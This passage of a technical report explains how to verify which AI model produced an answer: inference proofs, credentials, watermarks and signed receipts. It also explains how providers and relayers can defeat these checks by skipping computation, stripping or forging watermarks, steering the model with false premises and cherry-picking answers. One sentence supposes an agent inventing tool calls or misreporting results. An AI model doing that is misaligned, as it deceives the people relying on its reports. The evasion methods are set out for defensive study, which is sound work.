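The system draws 315 samples, 105 each from the work on the input, the work on the reply, and the choice of tokens. If these three groups were combined, a provider could exploit a long prompt. With 10,000 tokens of prompt and 500 of reply, the reply accounts for only about 5% of the computing, so the provider could write all of it with a model that costs less to run and about 95% of the work would still be correct.

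Fewer samples are enough if the provider can't retry in private. *Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) proved five of the 163 blocks in a run of Llama-2-70B in 1,259 seconds. Only three of its samples came from inside the model. Song, who compares the scheme with FlashProve-Next, reports that a provider choosing the samples by hash could find a favorable set in 12.5 milliseconds, so the scheme needs random numbers from an outside source.

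FlashProve-Next has a similar mode with 153 samples. The client or an auditor saves the provider's commitment and only then releases an unpredictable number that determines the samples. A later reader would need evidence that the commitment came first, such as a dated entry for it in a public log and a random number published afterwards.

### What a sample can miss

The threshold of one half is adjustable, but a stricter threshold needs more samples and a more expensive proof.

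| Share of wrong work that the proof rules out | Samples | Proving cost compared with the default |
|---|---|---|
| 50% or more | 315 | 1 |
| 30% or more | 615 | 1.95 times |
| 20% or more | 981 | 3.1 times |
| 10% or more | 2,073 | 6.6 times |

Song warns that, at the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the work in every reply and still be accepted. That is the limit of the formal guarantee, but the sampling is stricter because a single bad sample makes the proof fail. If 49% of the work in one group were wrong, the probability that all 105 samples would miss it is about 2⁻¹⁰², so retrying wouldn't help. If only 10% were wrong, about one attempt in 64,000 would succeed, and a provider could easily make that many attempts.

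One wrong word may matter more to a patient than half of the arithmetic does. Suppose the provider runs CareLine honestly and then changes a single token in a 300-token reply, turning "unsafe" into "safe". The 105 samples of token choices miss the change about 70% of the time, and if they catch it, the provider can retry. Song lists this kind of tampering as something the system does not protect against. A full proof like Sable's would expose it.

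Sampling also depends on counting wrong work correctly. In one test, Song skipped every other layer of a model and recorded zeros as the inputs to the skipped parts. Those parts passed because anything multiplied by zero is zero. Only 0.01% of the work counted as wrong, although the provider had saved 38%. Song then changed the counting rule so that each piece also depends on the pieces before it. For the same test under the new rule, the paper reports both 38% and 98.7%, and only 98.7% is above the default threshold.

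A provider could still blank out the prompt's internal results above an early layer. Song estimates that this would save about 70% of the work on the prompt in a large model, with only about 4% counted as wrong. Song considers this too exotic to defend against and hasn't measured how it would affect the answers. On long texts, a provider could also ignore the earlier words that influence the answer least. If it knew exactly which words these were, it could save up to 55% of the computation at 32,768 tokens without exceeding the rounding allowance, or up to 37% if the software recorded one more number for each attention step.

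The more ordinary forms of cheating were easier to detect. When Song substituted another model or quantized the weights, more than two-thirds of the work counted as wrong even under the original rule. In a separate trial with just 12 samples, the verifier accepted an honest proof and rejected 13 dishonest ones, including proofs for 4-bit weights, a shortened context and an altered system prompt.

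So far, the sampling hasn't made proofs fast. The 315-sample proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters as the model in Sable's main test, took 3,878 seconds on a consumer GPU, about 1,000 times as long as generating the reply. The 153-sample version took 570 seconds on a larger GPU, which gives the factor of 103. Both factors are larger than FlashProve's, although Song's proofs cover whole replies and random sampling.

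The smaller version benefits the later reader because its proof is 8 MiB, compared with about 135 MiB for Sable. Checking this smaller proof took about 11 seconds on an ordinary processor. Recording the computation slowed serving by 1% to 13% in tests on a 4-billion-parameter model.

### A client that checks each product

If the model is open, the client can check the server's arithmetic as the results arrive. In Maverick, a system that Merbaum and colleagues released in September 2026, the server runs the model and sends the client every matrix product. The client repeats the lighter steps in between, such as normalization and attention, and checks the products.

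Freivalds' check doesn't save work here. To produce each token, a model multiplies matrices of weights by a single list of numbers, and multiplying the weights by a random list takes just as long. Maverick uses a random list of mostly zeros, so the client needs only a few rows of the matrix. By itself, such a list would miss most small errors. If one of 5,000 entries is wrong and 100 numbers in the list are nonzero, the check finds the error only 2% of the time.

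An error-correcting code, like those behind the weight commitments, solves this problem by spreading out any error. If every error affected at least a fifth of the entries in the encoded list, a check of 100 random positions would miss it with probability 0.8¹⁰⁰, or about one in five billion. Errors also have a small chance of cancelling out, so the client repeats the check to make both chances negligible.

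The encoded weights are the same for every request, so one party can compute and publish them for everyone, and anyone can confirm they are correct. But clients have to store them, which Merbaum and colleagues call a key bottleneck.

The server does almost no extra work. Over a one-gigabit-per-second connection, a laptop without a separate GPU received 7 to 15 tokens per second from the 400-billion-parameter Llama 4, and a desktop with a 16 GB GPU received 24 to 33. A 300-token answer would take the laptop 20 to 43 seconds. Maverick also rounds the numbers in its matrix products to integers, but this changed perplexity by at most 0.2%, far less than in Sable.

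Merbaum and colleagues designed Maverick for the client, and his word that the check succeeded is no evidence for anyone else. But the check uses no secret key, so he could save everything the server sent and pass it on. A later reader could then repeat the check with random numbers generated on her own computer. The saved data would include the result of every matrix product for every token, far too much to attach to a forum post. Her computer would also have to reproduce the rounding in the steps between the products, or a genuine record could fail the check. A reader with enough hardware to run the model would find it simpler to run it herself.

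The table compares the methods from the point of view of someone who finds the post later.

| Method | Who can check | Can a later reader check the post? | Overhead | What can escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical tests | Anyone with an account and reference answers | No, they describe the service as a whole | Many test questions; nothing for the provider | Quantized versions of small models; substitution in a fifth of replies |
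| TOPLOC | Anyone with the weights and the full prompt | No, a forger can make a valid fingerprint | 258 bytes per 32 tokens; one quick run to check | Text that another model wrote |
| Rerun with the same seed | Anyone with the weights, the full prompt and the seed | Yes, for an open model with a public prompt | One run to check | Changes no larger than ordinary rounding differences |
| Random audits | The auditor | Only if the provider has proved that answer | About as much computing as serving, for 1% of replies with Song's prover | Occasional cheating |
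| FlashProve-Next | Anyone | Yes, if the samples come from the hash | About 1,000 times the generation time, or 103 with an outside random number | Changes to a few tokens; a small share of wrong work |
| Maverick | The client of an open model | In principle, with the complete record | Almost none for the server; storage and bandwidth for the client | Wrong products only by a negligible chance; closed models are out of reach |

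## What remains when the text is copied, stripped of its credential or paraphrased?

Receipts, proofs and content credentials all refer to one exact string of characters, and people who share text often change it. Suppose CareLine gave the member this answer and signed a receipt for it:

*Ibuprofen can make lisinopril less effective and may harm your kidneys. A single dose is unlikely to cause problems if your kidneys are healthy. Do not take the two together regularly unless your doctor agrees. Acetaminophen is usually a safer choice for pain.*

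### Five things that can happen to the answer

The member may copy the four sentences into a post without the receipt. The words still match the receipt's digest, but a reader can't verify anything from the text alone. If the member sends her the receipt a month later, every check that would have worked on the first day still works, provided she can also get the hardware report and the certificates.

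CareLine's software might instead have put a C2PA manifest inside the text as invisible characters, which the forum deletes. The visible words don't change, and the hard binding skips the bytes that hold the manifest, so the words should still match a copy of the manifest stored elsewhere. If the forum deletes only some of the invisible characters, a validator can't decode the rest. Some software also changes visible characters, for example by curling straight quotation marks, and then the text no longer matches even a stored copy.

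Another member may quote only the second sentence. A reader can't check that sentence alone against the receipt, because its digest has no usable relation to the digest of the whole answer. If she also gets the other three sentences, she can hash the complete answer and see that the quotation comes from it.

Replacing "Acetaminophen" with "Tylenol" makes the check fail, and so does deleting "not" from the third sentence. The reader needs the original to see whether the edit changed the meaning.

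Finally, someone may paraphrase the answer or translate it into Spanish. A reader who can find the original and its receipt can verify the original, but the cryptography doesn't help her judge whether the new version means the same. CareLine could make the translation itself and sign a record linking it to the original, as in Duddu and He's chain of statements, but the record would show only which model translated the answer, not that the translation is accurate.

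### Why a signature can't allow small changes

A signature scheme is secure only if nobody without the private key can produce a valid signature for a text the signer never signed. An edited answer is such a text, so if the old signature still passed, anyone could forge a signed answer by editing a genuine one.

Converting the text to a standard form, as Guan's scheme does, removes a fixed list of differences such as double spaces, but no list could cover every harmless rewording and exclude every harmful one. A small edit can change the meaning more than a large one, since deleting "not" from a piece of advice reverses it, while a good translation preserves the advice despite changing nearly every word.

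Measuring similarity doesn't solve the problem either. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, compare two measures. One counts inserted, deleted or replaced tokens, so it treats a faithful paraphrase as a large change. The other compares embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and it can miss a negation, a changed name or a critical fact, which are all ways a medical answer can go wrong.

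### What platforms do with credentials

A file can lose its credential when someone posts it on a large platform. In October 2025, a reporter made a video with OpenAI's Sora, confirmed that it had a content credential, and posted it on eight platforms. All eight removed the credential, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Only YouTube told users that the video was "altered or synthetic", in a description they had to click to see.

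A later test had better results for labels but not for the credentials themselves. For *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in September 2026. Fifteen of the files had machine-readable signals of their origin. The platforms labeled 36 of the 59 uploads as AI-made, ranging from 7 of 17 on X to 14 of 17 on Instagram. When the researchers downloaded the files, most of the original signals were gone. Those that remained were signals that OpenAI's and Google's checking tools could detect, and Google's tool looks for a watermark in the picture itself. TikTok consistently added its own signals to the files it had labeled. The sample was small, every file came from the same short prompt, and the work has not yet passed peer review.

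Indicator, an online publication, tested labels on a larger scale. In its first audit, in October 2025, five platforms labeled 169 of 516 AI-made posts. In March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest each labeled 67% of the uploads, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third, while Instagram labeled 15 of 105 images. The results depended partly on which company's AI had made the file. IPTC, a standards body for the news industry, notes that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube recognized everything from OpenAI's models, but that some Meta AI images were labeled on Instagram and not on LinkedIn, TikTok or YouTube.

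A label is a poor substitute for a credential because the platform reads the signed record, discards it and displays only a short summary, which the reader has to trust the platform to get right. If the member posted CareLine's medication chart, the label would probably identify it as AI-made, which she already knew, and leave out which provider had signed it.

These tests used images and video. The losses could be worse for text, because retyping a sentence or copying it from a screenshot preserves only the words.

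*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that distrusting every post without a credential would make sense only if honest people attached credentials to everything, including what they wrote themselves, and platforms widely preserved them. Until then, readers should follow the policy of OpenAI, which draws no conclusion when its image checker finds no signal.

### Looking up an answer by its digest

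A registry can repair the first two kinds of loss. The member, or CareLine's software, files the receipt and hardware report in the registry under the digest of the answer. The reader's software hashes the text in the post, looks up that digest, and checks whatever comes back as if it had been attached to the post. The registry's operator has no signing key, so it can't forge a receipt, but it can withhold one.

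If the registry has no match, the reader can't tell whether CareLine never wrote the answer, someone altered it, or nobody filed the receipt. A short answer can match too many receipts. If CareLine has told thousands of people "Yes, that is safe", the lookup would return all of those receipts without showing which question the posted answer was responding to.

Privacy is harder to protect in a registry than in a receipt, because salting the digests would stop the reader from looking up answers. The registry's operator can also see which answers people are checking.

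A registry that stored the full text could search for near matches and show the reader the original beside an edited copy. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, mention this approach as one way to identify AI text, but warn that it requires scale and coordination and that someone would have to store every exchange with the model. A registry for a medical assistant should store an answer only when the client decides to publish it, because storing text that is already public reveals little more.

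### Signatures that survive quotation

To make single sentences checkable, CareLine's software can hash them separately and combine the digests in a Merkle tree. For each of the four sentences, it computes

hᵢ = H(sᵢ ‖ i ‖ sentence i)

where sᵢ is a salt and i is the sentence's position. It then signs the root

R = H(H(h₁ ‖ h₂) ‖ H(h₃ ‖ h₄))

together with the number of sentences. Someone who quotes the second sentence adds its salt and position, the digest h₁, the combined digest H(h₃ ‖ h₄), and the signature. The reader's software hashes the quotation to get h₂, computes R from the other values, and checks the signature. The two extra digests take 64 bytes with SHA-256. An answer of 16 sentences would need four digests.

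The reader learns that the quoted sentence is the second of four in an answer that CareLine signed. She can't see the other three, and the salts prevent her from confirming a guess about what they say. The signature won't show whether the sentence is misleading without them.

This method also limits the damage from a light edit. After the change to "Tylenol", the first three sentences still pass and only the fourth fails, so the reader knows which sentence to check.

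A single signed root shows that all the sentences come from the same answer. Signing each sentence independently would be simpler, but someone could then assemble a new answer from sentences that CareLine had written for different patients. The signing and checking software also have to divide the text in the same way, which can be difficult when a sentence contains "Dr." or "2.5 mg". An AIR receipt has one digest for the whole response, so a provider would have to extend the format or put the root in the digest field.

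### How a text watermark works

These repairs all depend on exact text, so they fail when a sentence is reworded. A watermark is a pattern spread over many word choices, so some of it can remain after a few words change.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about cold weather that could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A random number normally determines the choice, but the watermark uses a secret key and the preceding few words instead. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Dathathri and colleagues at Google DeepMind developed for Gemini.

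Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 60% and "grey" 40%. In its simplest form, the method works as follows.

1. The software hashes the secret key together with the last four tokens.
2. It uses the result to assign each possible next word a 0 or a 1. Here "grey" gets 1 and "overcast" gets 0.
3. It draws two words at random, using the model's probabilities.
4. It keeps the word with the higher number, or either one at random if the numbers are equal.

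"Overcast" now wins only if both draws produce it, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time, so "grey" appears 64% of the time instead of 40%. After a different set of four tokens, "overcast" may get the 1, or both words may get the same number. Averaged over all the possibilities, "grey" still appears 40% of the time.

SynthID-Text repeats the contest in layers, like a knockout tournament. With three layers, it starts with eight draws. Each layer has its own set of zeros and ones. Most of the published tests used 30 layers.

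To test a text, someone with the key recomputes the number for every token. The model isn't needed. In unmarked text, about half of the tokens have a 1. In marked text with one layer, the expected share is

1/2 + (1 − C)/4

where C is the probability that two draws produce the same word. For "overcast" and "grey", C is 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the expected share is 62%. If k of the n tokens have a 1, the score is

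(k − n/2) / √(n/4)

which measures how far the count is from an even split. The table shows typical scores for a text in which every token offers a choice like this one.

| Tokens | Typical number of ones | Score | Chance that an unmarked text has at least as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 16 | 1.4 | About 1 in 9 |
| 100 | 62 | 2.4 | About 1 in 100 |
| 400 | 248 | 4.8 | About 1 in a million |

The method has little effect on speed or user ratings. On a 7-billion-parameter model, using 30 layers increased the time per token by 0.57%. Dathathri and colleagues compared user ratings for about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses. The thumbs-up rate differed by 0.01% and the thumbs-down rate by 0.02%, no more than chance would produce.

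### Short, factual and edited texts

Real text allows fewer word choices than assumed in the table. Anthropic's example is the title of Newton's *Principia Mathematica*, where only one word can follow "Principia". CareLine can't replace "lisinopril" with another word either, so a medical answer carries a weaker watermark than a story of the same length.

A watermark has no choices to mark when a model always picks its most probable word. Watermarking therefore conflicts with FlashProve and DeepProve, whose proofs of inference cover only that way of choosing words. Solberg's system covers random sampling, but it derives its random numbers from public values, while a watermark derives them from a secret key. A proof of a watermarked answer would have to treat that key as one of the provider's secrets.

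Editing weakens the mark by more than the share of tokens changed. Each token's number depends on that token and the four before it, so replacing one token can disturb five numbers. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, about 59% (0.9⁵) of the numbers still follow the pattern. Delbianco and colleagues show that, because the detector can't identify which ones, the strength of the evidence falls with the square of that share, to about 35%. The detector then needs almost three times as much text for the same evidence.

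A simulation with a one-layer watermark confirmed the calculation. After 10% of the tokens had been replaced, the detector found the mark in 24% of marked texts with 200 tokens and in 90% of marked texts with 3,200. Results for most of the other 200-token texts were inconclusive. The simulation did not include paraphrase or translation. Commercial watermarks with many layers may do better, but CareLine's answer has only 43 words, and the EU's code of practice asks companies to mark free text when it is longer than 200 tokens.

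Delbianco and colleagues also found that a detector can give confident wrong answers if its operator sets it up using only unedited text. When they replaced 15% of the tokens, such a detector reported no support for a watermark in 80% to 99.8% of watermarked texts, compared with an intended error rate of 10%. The operator therefore has to state how much editing the test allows for and report an inconclusive result for texts outside that range.

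Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove Claude's mark completely, but that replacing every word will. If Claude only corrects the grammar in a person's text, it chooses so few words that the mark may be too weak to detect. When Claude translates a text, it chooses every word, so the translation carries the mark even though someone else wrote the original. If the member used Claude to translate CareLine's answer into Spanish, CareLine's receipt would no longer match the text, and a detector could correctly indicate that Claude was involved.

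### A provider's mark and a signed record

According to Anthropic, its key can show only how likely it is that Claude wrote part of a text. It can't distinguish a text Claude wrote from one Claude heavily edited. The member could write his own advice about ibuprofen, ask Claude to rewrite it, and post a paragraph that carries a genuine mark but contains his own dangerous mistake.

A receipt backed by sound hardware evidence supports a much narrower claim than a watermark does, because it ties the exact words of a response to one request and one set of weights, and it can cover the configuration too. The watermark doesn't identify the system prompt, the question or the date. It also doesn't show that the words are unchanged, because a mark that survives harmless edits can't be relied on to reveal harmful ones. Someone could delete "not" from a long marked answer without noticeably changing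 the detection score.

A watermark therefore isn't enough to establish that the certificate for CareLine applies to a text. The watermark might link the text to the provider's models in general, but the certifier examined only one of those models, in one configuration.

Most later readers can't test for the watermark themselves. By December 2026, Anthropic had opened its detector only to certain organizations, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some companies that need to check their own output. Its text watermark may be unreliable on six older models when a developer changes the sampling settings. Search Engine Journal reports that Google watermarks text from the Gemini app, and that OpenAI's list of supported formats included images and audio but not text. Dathathri and colleagues write that watermarking is difficult to enforce on open models, which anyone can run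 with their own software.

### A watermark that leads to a stored record

A watermark and a signed record can work together if the watermark helps the reader find the record. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) describes this for images. A manifest can describe a picture's history in detail but may be lost in a screenshot. A watermark holds much less information but may survive and lead back to a copy of the manifest.

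SynthID-Text's watermark can't identify a particular receipt, because a detector can only find whether the mark is present. *MirrorMark* (2026) calls this a zero-bit watermark and proposes a multi-bit one, which also carries a message. Identifying one receipt among a billion would take a 30-bit message, since 2 to the power 30 is slightly more than a billion. The detector would have to recover all 30 bits from the same limited supply of word choices, so this would suit a long report better than CareLine's four sentences.

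If the pointer survives, the reader can retrieve the original answer with its receipt and compare it with the post. This would help most after a light edit, when a lookup by digest finds nothing. The receipt would verify only the stored original, so the reader would still have to judge whether the differences mattered.

### Removing and imitating a mark

*Watermarks in the Sand* (Zhang, Edelman and colleagues, 2023) proved a limit on how durable any watermark can be. In the paper's terms, a watermark is strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can remove it without making the text significantly worse. A weak watermark only has to survive specified changes, possibly just copying and pasting.

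Their theorem about strong watermarks makes two assumptions. First, the attacker can judge whether one response to a request is as good as another. Second, he can make small random changes that have a reasonable chance of preserving quality, and enough of these changes can lead from the original to a wide range of other good responses. An efficient attacker can then almost always obtain an unmarked response at least as good as the marked one, without having the secret key or knowing which watermark the provider uses.

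Zhang and colleagues argue that both assumptions are realistic and will become more so, because a model that can write good answers can usually recognize them too. In their tests on Llama-2-7B, the average scores for three watermarks fell below the usual detection threshold, and GPT-4 rated the new texts only slightly lower than the originals. The tests did not include SynthID-Text, which came out a year later.

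The assumptions are less plausible for a request that has only one good answer, but such an answer has no room for a watermark anyway. The theorem doesn't require the new response to keep the meaning of the old one. A student who wants to hide that a model wrote his essay needs only another essay that would get the same grade. Someone who wants to pass on CareLine's advice has to keep the advice the same, which is harder. Delbianco and colleagues caution that the theorem doesn't make every watermark useless, since many people who share a text aren't trying to remove its watermark.

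For the reader of the blood pressure post, a forged watermark is a greater danger than a removed one. The person who posts a paragraph under CareLine's name wants people to believe that CareLine wrote it, so he has no reason to remove a genuine watermark but might want to add a false one. *DITTO*, a 2025 paper, reports highly effective imitation of SynthID's watermark and of an older type that works differently. Dathathri and colleagues had already listed imitation among the weaknesses of watermarks like theirs. A positive result is therefore weaker evidence when someone has a motive to fake it, even if the pattern is very unlikely to have arisen by chance.

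### Watermarks that anyone can check

Keeping the key secret makes imitation harder, but it also prevents the public from running the test. If Anthropic published its key, anyone could use it to choose words that fit the pattern. Digital signatures don't have this problem, because the key that checks them can be public.

Zhang and colleagues mention a 2023 scheme by Fairoze and colleagues that places a publicly checkable signature in the words themselves. The scheme uses rejection sampling, redrawing words until they meet a condition.

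1. The model writes an opening passage, and the software signs its digest. The signature is a string of bits.
2. The model writes the next few words. If the first bit of their hash equals the first bit of the signature, the software keeps them. Otherwise the model tries again.
3. The software repeats this for every bit of the signature.
4. The reader's software hashes each group of words, reads off the signature, and uses the public key to check it against the opening passage.

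The evidence is part of the wording, so it survives if a platform removes the metadata and every invisible character. Anyone can check it with only the text and a public key they have reason to trust, and nobody can forge it for a new passage without the private key.

However, embedding a 64-byte signature takes a lot of text. At three words per bit, its 512 bits would need 1,536 words after the opening passage. The signature also doesn't protect the words that hold it, so a reader shouldn't assume that they are unchanged. Changing even one letter of the opening passage makes the signature fail, just as it would if the signature were in a separate file. Error correction could allow the software to recover the signature after a few changes to the later words, but not to accept a different opening.

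## What happens when someone else passes on a certified answer?

Anyone who passes on a response (a relayer) can mislead readers without changing a word. Suppose the member of the blood pressure group posts an answer exactly as CareLine generated it, and the receipt, hardware report and certificate all pass. He may still have told CareLine what to write, picked one answer out of a hundred, or reused an answer to a different question. An app might also quote the answer inside an argument that did not come from CareLine.

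### Steering the answer

The member could write to CareLine, "My doctor has tested my kidneys and approved a week of ibuprofen with my lisinopril. Confirm in one short sentence, without repeating the background." CareLine replies, "Yes, you can take ibuprofen with lisinopril this week." The reply is reasonable given what he wrote, but no doctor tested his kidneys, and he posts only the reply.

If he shows the reader the question, she can check it against the receipt, but she also needs the earlier messages, because one of them may contain the false premise. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to verify AI agents that run on other people's computers, notes that programs calling a model such as OpenAI's resend the whole conversation with every request. A digest of such a request covers the earlier messages too. If the provider's server stores the history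 instead, a digest of the latest message alone would miss a false premise in an earlier one.

*VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026) links the messages explicitly by putting each question and its answer into a hash chain, like the one *KNOX* builds from an agent's actions. The extra data adds 0.9% to the size of a record with 21 kilobytes of text. To share part of a conversation, the user picks some question-and-answer pairs, the software links them into a new chain, and both the user and the server sign the end of it. This protects the user from a server that alters or drops something he meant to share, but it does much less to protect the reader from the user, because he can leave the false premise out of the part he shares.

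Guan's scheme also lets the client choose whether a signature covers the entire request, everything except certain fields, or only certain fields. The last two options exist because gateways legitimately add things like tracking numbers. But a dishonest client could ask for a signature that covers the model's name and not the messages, so the reader's software has to check which option the client chose.

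If the member refuses to show the request, the reader knows only that CareLine wrote the sentence in reply to something. The provider could prevent this by putting the full conversation in every receipt meant for sharing. The member would then have to post without a receipt or show the whole conversation, including anything private that the person asking had written.

### Selecting one answer out of many

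Suppose CareLine warns against the combination 98% of the time and calls it safe 2% of the time. The chance that one try doesn't produce "safe" is 0.98. If the tries are independent, the chance that 100 tries produce at least one "safe" is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.13 = 0.87

The member needs only 35 tries for an even chance of getting the answer he wants. He then publishes that answer with its valid receipt, and nobody sees the other answers.

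Selection removes nearly all of the post's value as evidence of how CareLine usually answers. Suppose a reader doesn't know whether CareLine answers "safe" 90% of the time or 2% of the time. If she knew that the member had asked only once, his post would favor the 90% rate by 0.90 to 0.02, or 45 to 1. If he was willing to ask up to 100 times, he would almost certainly get a "safe" answer at the 90% rate and would get one with probability 0.87 at the 2% rate, so the post would favor the 90% rate by only 1.15 to 1.

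One remedy is for the provider's software to count attempts and write the number in the receipt, such as "attempt 57 at this question." The member couldn't remove it without invalidating the signature, but he could get around the count by rewording the question or opening another account. To stop that, the provider would have to compare similar questions across all its users, which means keeping and analyzing what patients ask.

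The system of Xing and colleagues already records attempts within an account. Regenerating an answer adds a branch beside the old one, and deleting a conversation leaves a hash that still commits to it. The user and the server both sign a single value covering the whole account, so a user who had picked one answer out of 100 would reveal the other 99 if he opened his full record. He would therefore refuse to open it. Publishing everyone's records would remove that choice, but Xing and colleagues reject public logs like those used for website certificates because conversations are private.

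If a model's weights are public, the member can make repeated attempts without the provider logging them. In Solberg's proof system, the random draws depend on public values and the client's nonce. The member could try many nonces on his own computer and ask the provider to prove only the answer he wants, so the provider's log would show one request.

A better nonce would come from a source the member doesn't control, such as a randomness beacon, which publishes unpredictable values on a schedule. He would first publish a digest of his question and then have to use the beacon's next value as the nonce, so each registered question would give him one draw. Grigor and colleagues suggest beacons as a defense against old proofs, and beacons would also limit selection, though he could still register many questions under different names. Beacons would be inconvenient for ordinary users, who would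 have to decide to publish an answer before they had seen it.

A reader who knows the question can put it to CareLine herself, without the member's help. If the true rate of "safe" is 2%, she has an 82% chance of getting ten warnings in ten tries, and she would then know that the posted answer is unusual. This works only while the same version is in service. A certifier could save readers the trouble by publishing how often CareLine gives each answer to common questions.

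Selective disclosure is harder to notice when a company runs an agent for other people. Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, a trading agent that supplies evidence for each decision, but they acknowledge that a malicious operator can still choose which outputs to reveal, and when. An investor could verify every trade she was shown without learning how many decisions the operator had discarded.

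### Reusing an old answer

Another member writes that her mother has kidney disease, takes lisinopril and wants ibuprofen for her back. Someone replies with a genuine answer that CareLine gave a healthy 35-year-old man last spring: "A single dose is unlikely to cause problems."

*ZKPROV* (2025) describes a system for proving which dataset a model learned from. The system ties each proof to one prompt and one response so that nobody can reuse it in another context. This helps the daughter only if her software compares the signed prompt with her own question. If the software checks only the response, it will accept the old answer.

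She could instead demand a receipt made for her. She sends the relayer a nonce and an identifier, such as a digest of her public key, and he includes both in his request to CareLine. The identifier alone would be weaker, since he might have collected answers addressed to her earlier.

Even a fresh, personal receipt can be for an answer to the wrong question. The relayer could send CareLine her nonce with a question about a healthy man of 35. The nonce rules out an old answer, but she has to read the request to find out whether the answer is about her mother.

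A receipt for one person also suits a public group badly, because the other members didn't choose the nonce. They could use one that belongs to the discussion, such as

n = H(address of the discussion ‖ text of the question ‖ latest beacon value)

Anyone could recompute it later and see that CareLine answered a request marked as belonging to this discussion after the beacon published that value. The relayer has to ask CareLine again for every discussion, which takes more work than copying an old answer.

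Alternatively, software can remember the nonces it has seen. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Liu and Yu (2026) use 128-bit nonces and let each checking program keep such a list. The programs don't share their lists, so a relayer could show the same receipt once to each of a thousand readers.

These checks work even if the relayer is dishonest, because the daughter can reject any receipt without her nonce. But they can't be applied to existing posts, so for those she has to rely on the date and the request, if he shows them.

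### Wrapping the answer in something else

An uncertified app might write: "CareLine confirms that a single dose is unlikely to cause problems if your kidneys are healthy. You can therefore start our four-week ibuprofen plan." The statement about a single dose did come from CareLine, and a signature over it would pass verification. Readers could easily think that a green tick beside it covers the plan as well.

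The app could also give CareLine false information. Suppose it works as an agent, collects the patient's records and sends CareLine "Kidney function test: normal", although the laboratory reported reduced function. CareLine then gives advice suitable for a patient with healthy kidneys. Its receipt covers the false test result as part of the request, but doesn't show that the result is false.

Intermediaries may not even use the model they claim to use. Guan cites an audit of unofficial services that claimed to offer well-known models. The auditors found 17 such services in 187 research papers, and about 46% of the endpoints they tested failed a check of the model's identity.

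The remedy is to attest every step between the patient's records and the text on the screen. In Guan's scheme, each trusted intermediary signs a record of any change it makes to the request or the response. These signed records form a chain from the original to the final version. The chain shows who made each change but not whether it was reasonable, and the client may never see the versions in between.

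Liu and Yu consider companies that pass tasks to each other's agents. Each company's server software signs a hash of everything its agent releases, and a second record shows who gave the task to whom. If only the company receiving the task signs this second record, it can name any other company as its client. For example, the app could falsely claim that CareLine's provider had assigned it the four-week plan. Liu and Yu therefore require both companies to sign. In a test with 30 tasks, the signed records raised the average time per task from 771 to 813 milliseconds.

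The overhead is small, but the design depends on each company's signing software being trustworthy and on someone deciding which companies may join. It treats the agents and their tools as untrusted, so a false kidney result would go into the record exactly as the agent received it.

Two other designs record tool use in more detail. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), the software that runs an agent signs a record of each tool call, with digests of the input and output and a list of facts taken from the result. If the agent invents a call, misreports a result or ignores one, its answer won't match the records. This would expose an agent that misread the kidney test, but not a dishonest company that controls the signing software, unless that software runs in secure hardware the company can't defeat. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) links each claim an agent makes to the exact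 passage in a tool's output, using a hash, a position and a quotation. The reader could see that the first sentence of the app's advice comes from CareLine and look for any passage behind the four-week plan, but she would still have to judge whether the passage supports the claim.

If the laboratory signed the kidney test result, the agent could pass it on but not invent one. For this to work generally, every laboratory, pharmacy and drug database that an agent consults would have to sign its data, and the agent could still leave out a result. *KNOX*, the system for testing agents before release, has a similar limit. It records and restricts what an agent does with outside sources, on the assumption that an attacker can manipulate them.

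Combining evidence from many components raises a further difficulty. Grigor and colleagues list an agent's model, its tools and the way to check each one, then use a hash of that list as the agent's identity. They prove that the check for the whole agent is sound if the check for every component is, but only against attackers that all the component checks can withstand. If a company can forge the evidence for one tool, the other checks won't stop it. Their system handles one model that calls tools in sequence, and they leave agents that work in parallel or in hierarchies to future research.

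With secure hardware, the patient's software may check the app's machine, which checked CareLine's, which checked a database. Whether she can rely on the database depends on what each machine attested to and what it was authorized to attest to. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of secure hardware for agents, reports that no current design natively supports this kind of chain.

An app that refuses to take part can still quote CareLine. The reader can treat everything outside the quotation as the app's own unsigned claim, which is enough to reject the claim that the four-week plan is CareLine's advice. But to detect a false tool result, she needs both CareLine's full request and independent evidence of the kidney test.

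### Proving the source without the provider's help

If the provider doesn't issue receipts, the member may still be able to prove that an answer came from its website. An ordinary recording of his encrypted connection doesn't prove this, because he holds the key needed to forge it. TLSNotary, an open-source protocol, solves the problem by adding a witness to the connection. TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless* (2026) calls the witness a notary when it takes part on behalf of later readers.

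1. The member's software and the notary open the connection to CareLine's server together. Each holds part of the session key, so the member can't forge the server's messages alone.
2. The member sends his question and reads the reply. The notary sees only encrypted data.
3. The notary signs commitments to the data and to the server's identity.
4. The member reveals the parts he wants to share, and a reader checks them against the notary's signature.

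CareLine's provider doesn't have to do anything. According to TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the connection looks like any other to the server, although its timing might reveal that TLSNotary is being used. But the member has to involve the notary from the start, because the notary can't attest to a session that has already ended.

The reader has to trust that the notary didn't help the member invent the session. She could ask for statements from several independent notaries, so that all of them would have to join in the fraud. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a different arrangement where an agent records its own session with a server such as OpenAI's and then proves that certain fields were in the response. If no second party took part in the session, TLSNotary's objection applies, because the agent could forge the recording and then produce a valid proof about it.

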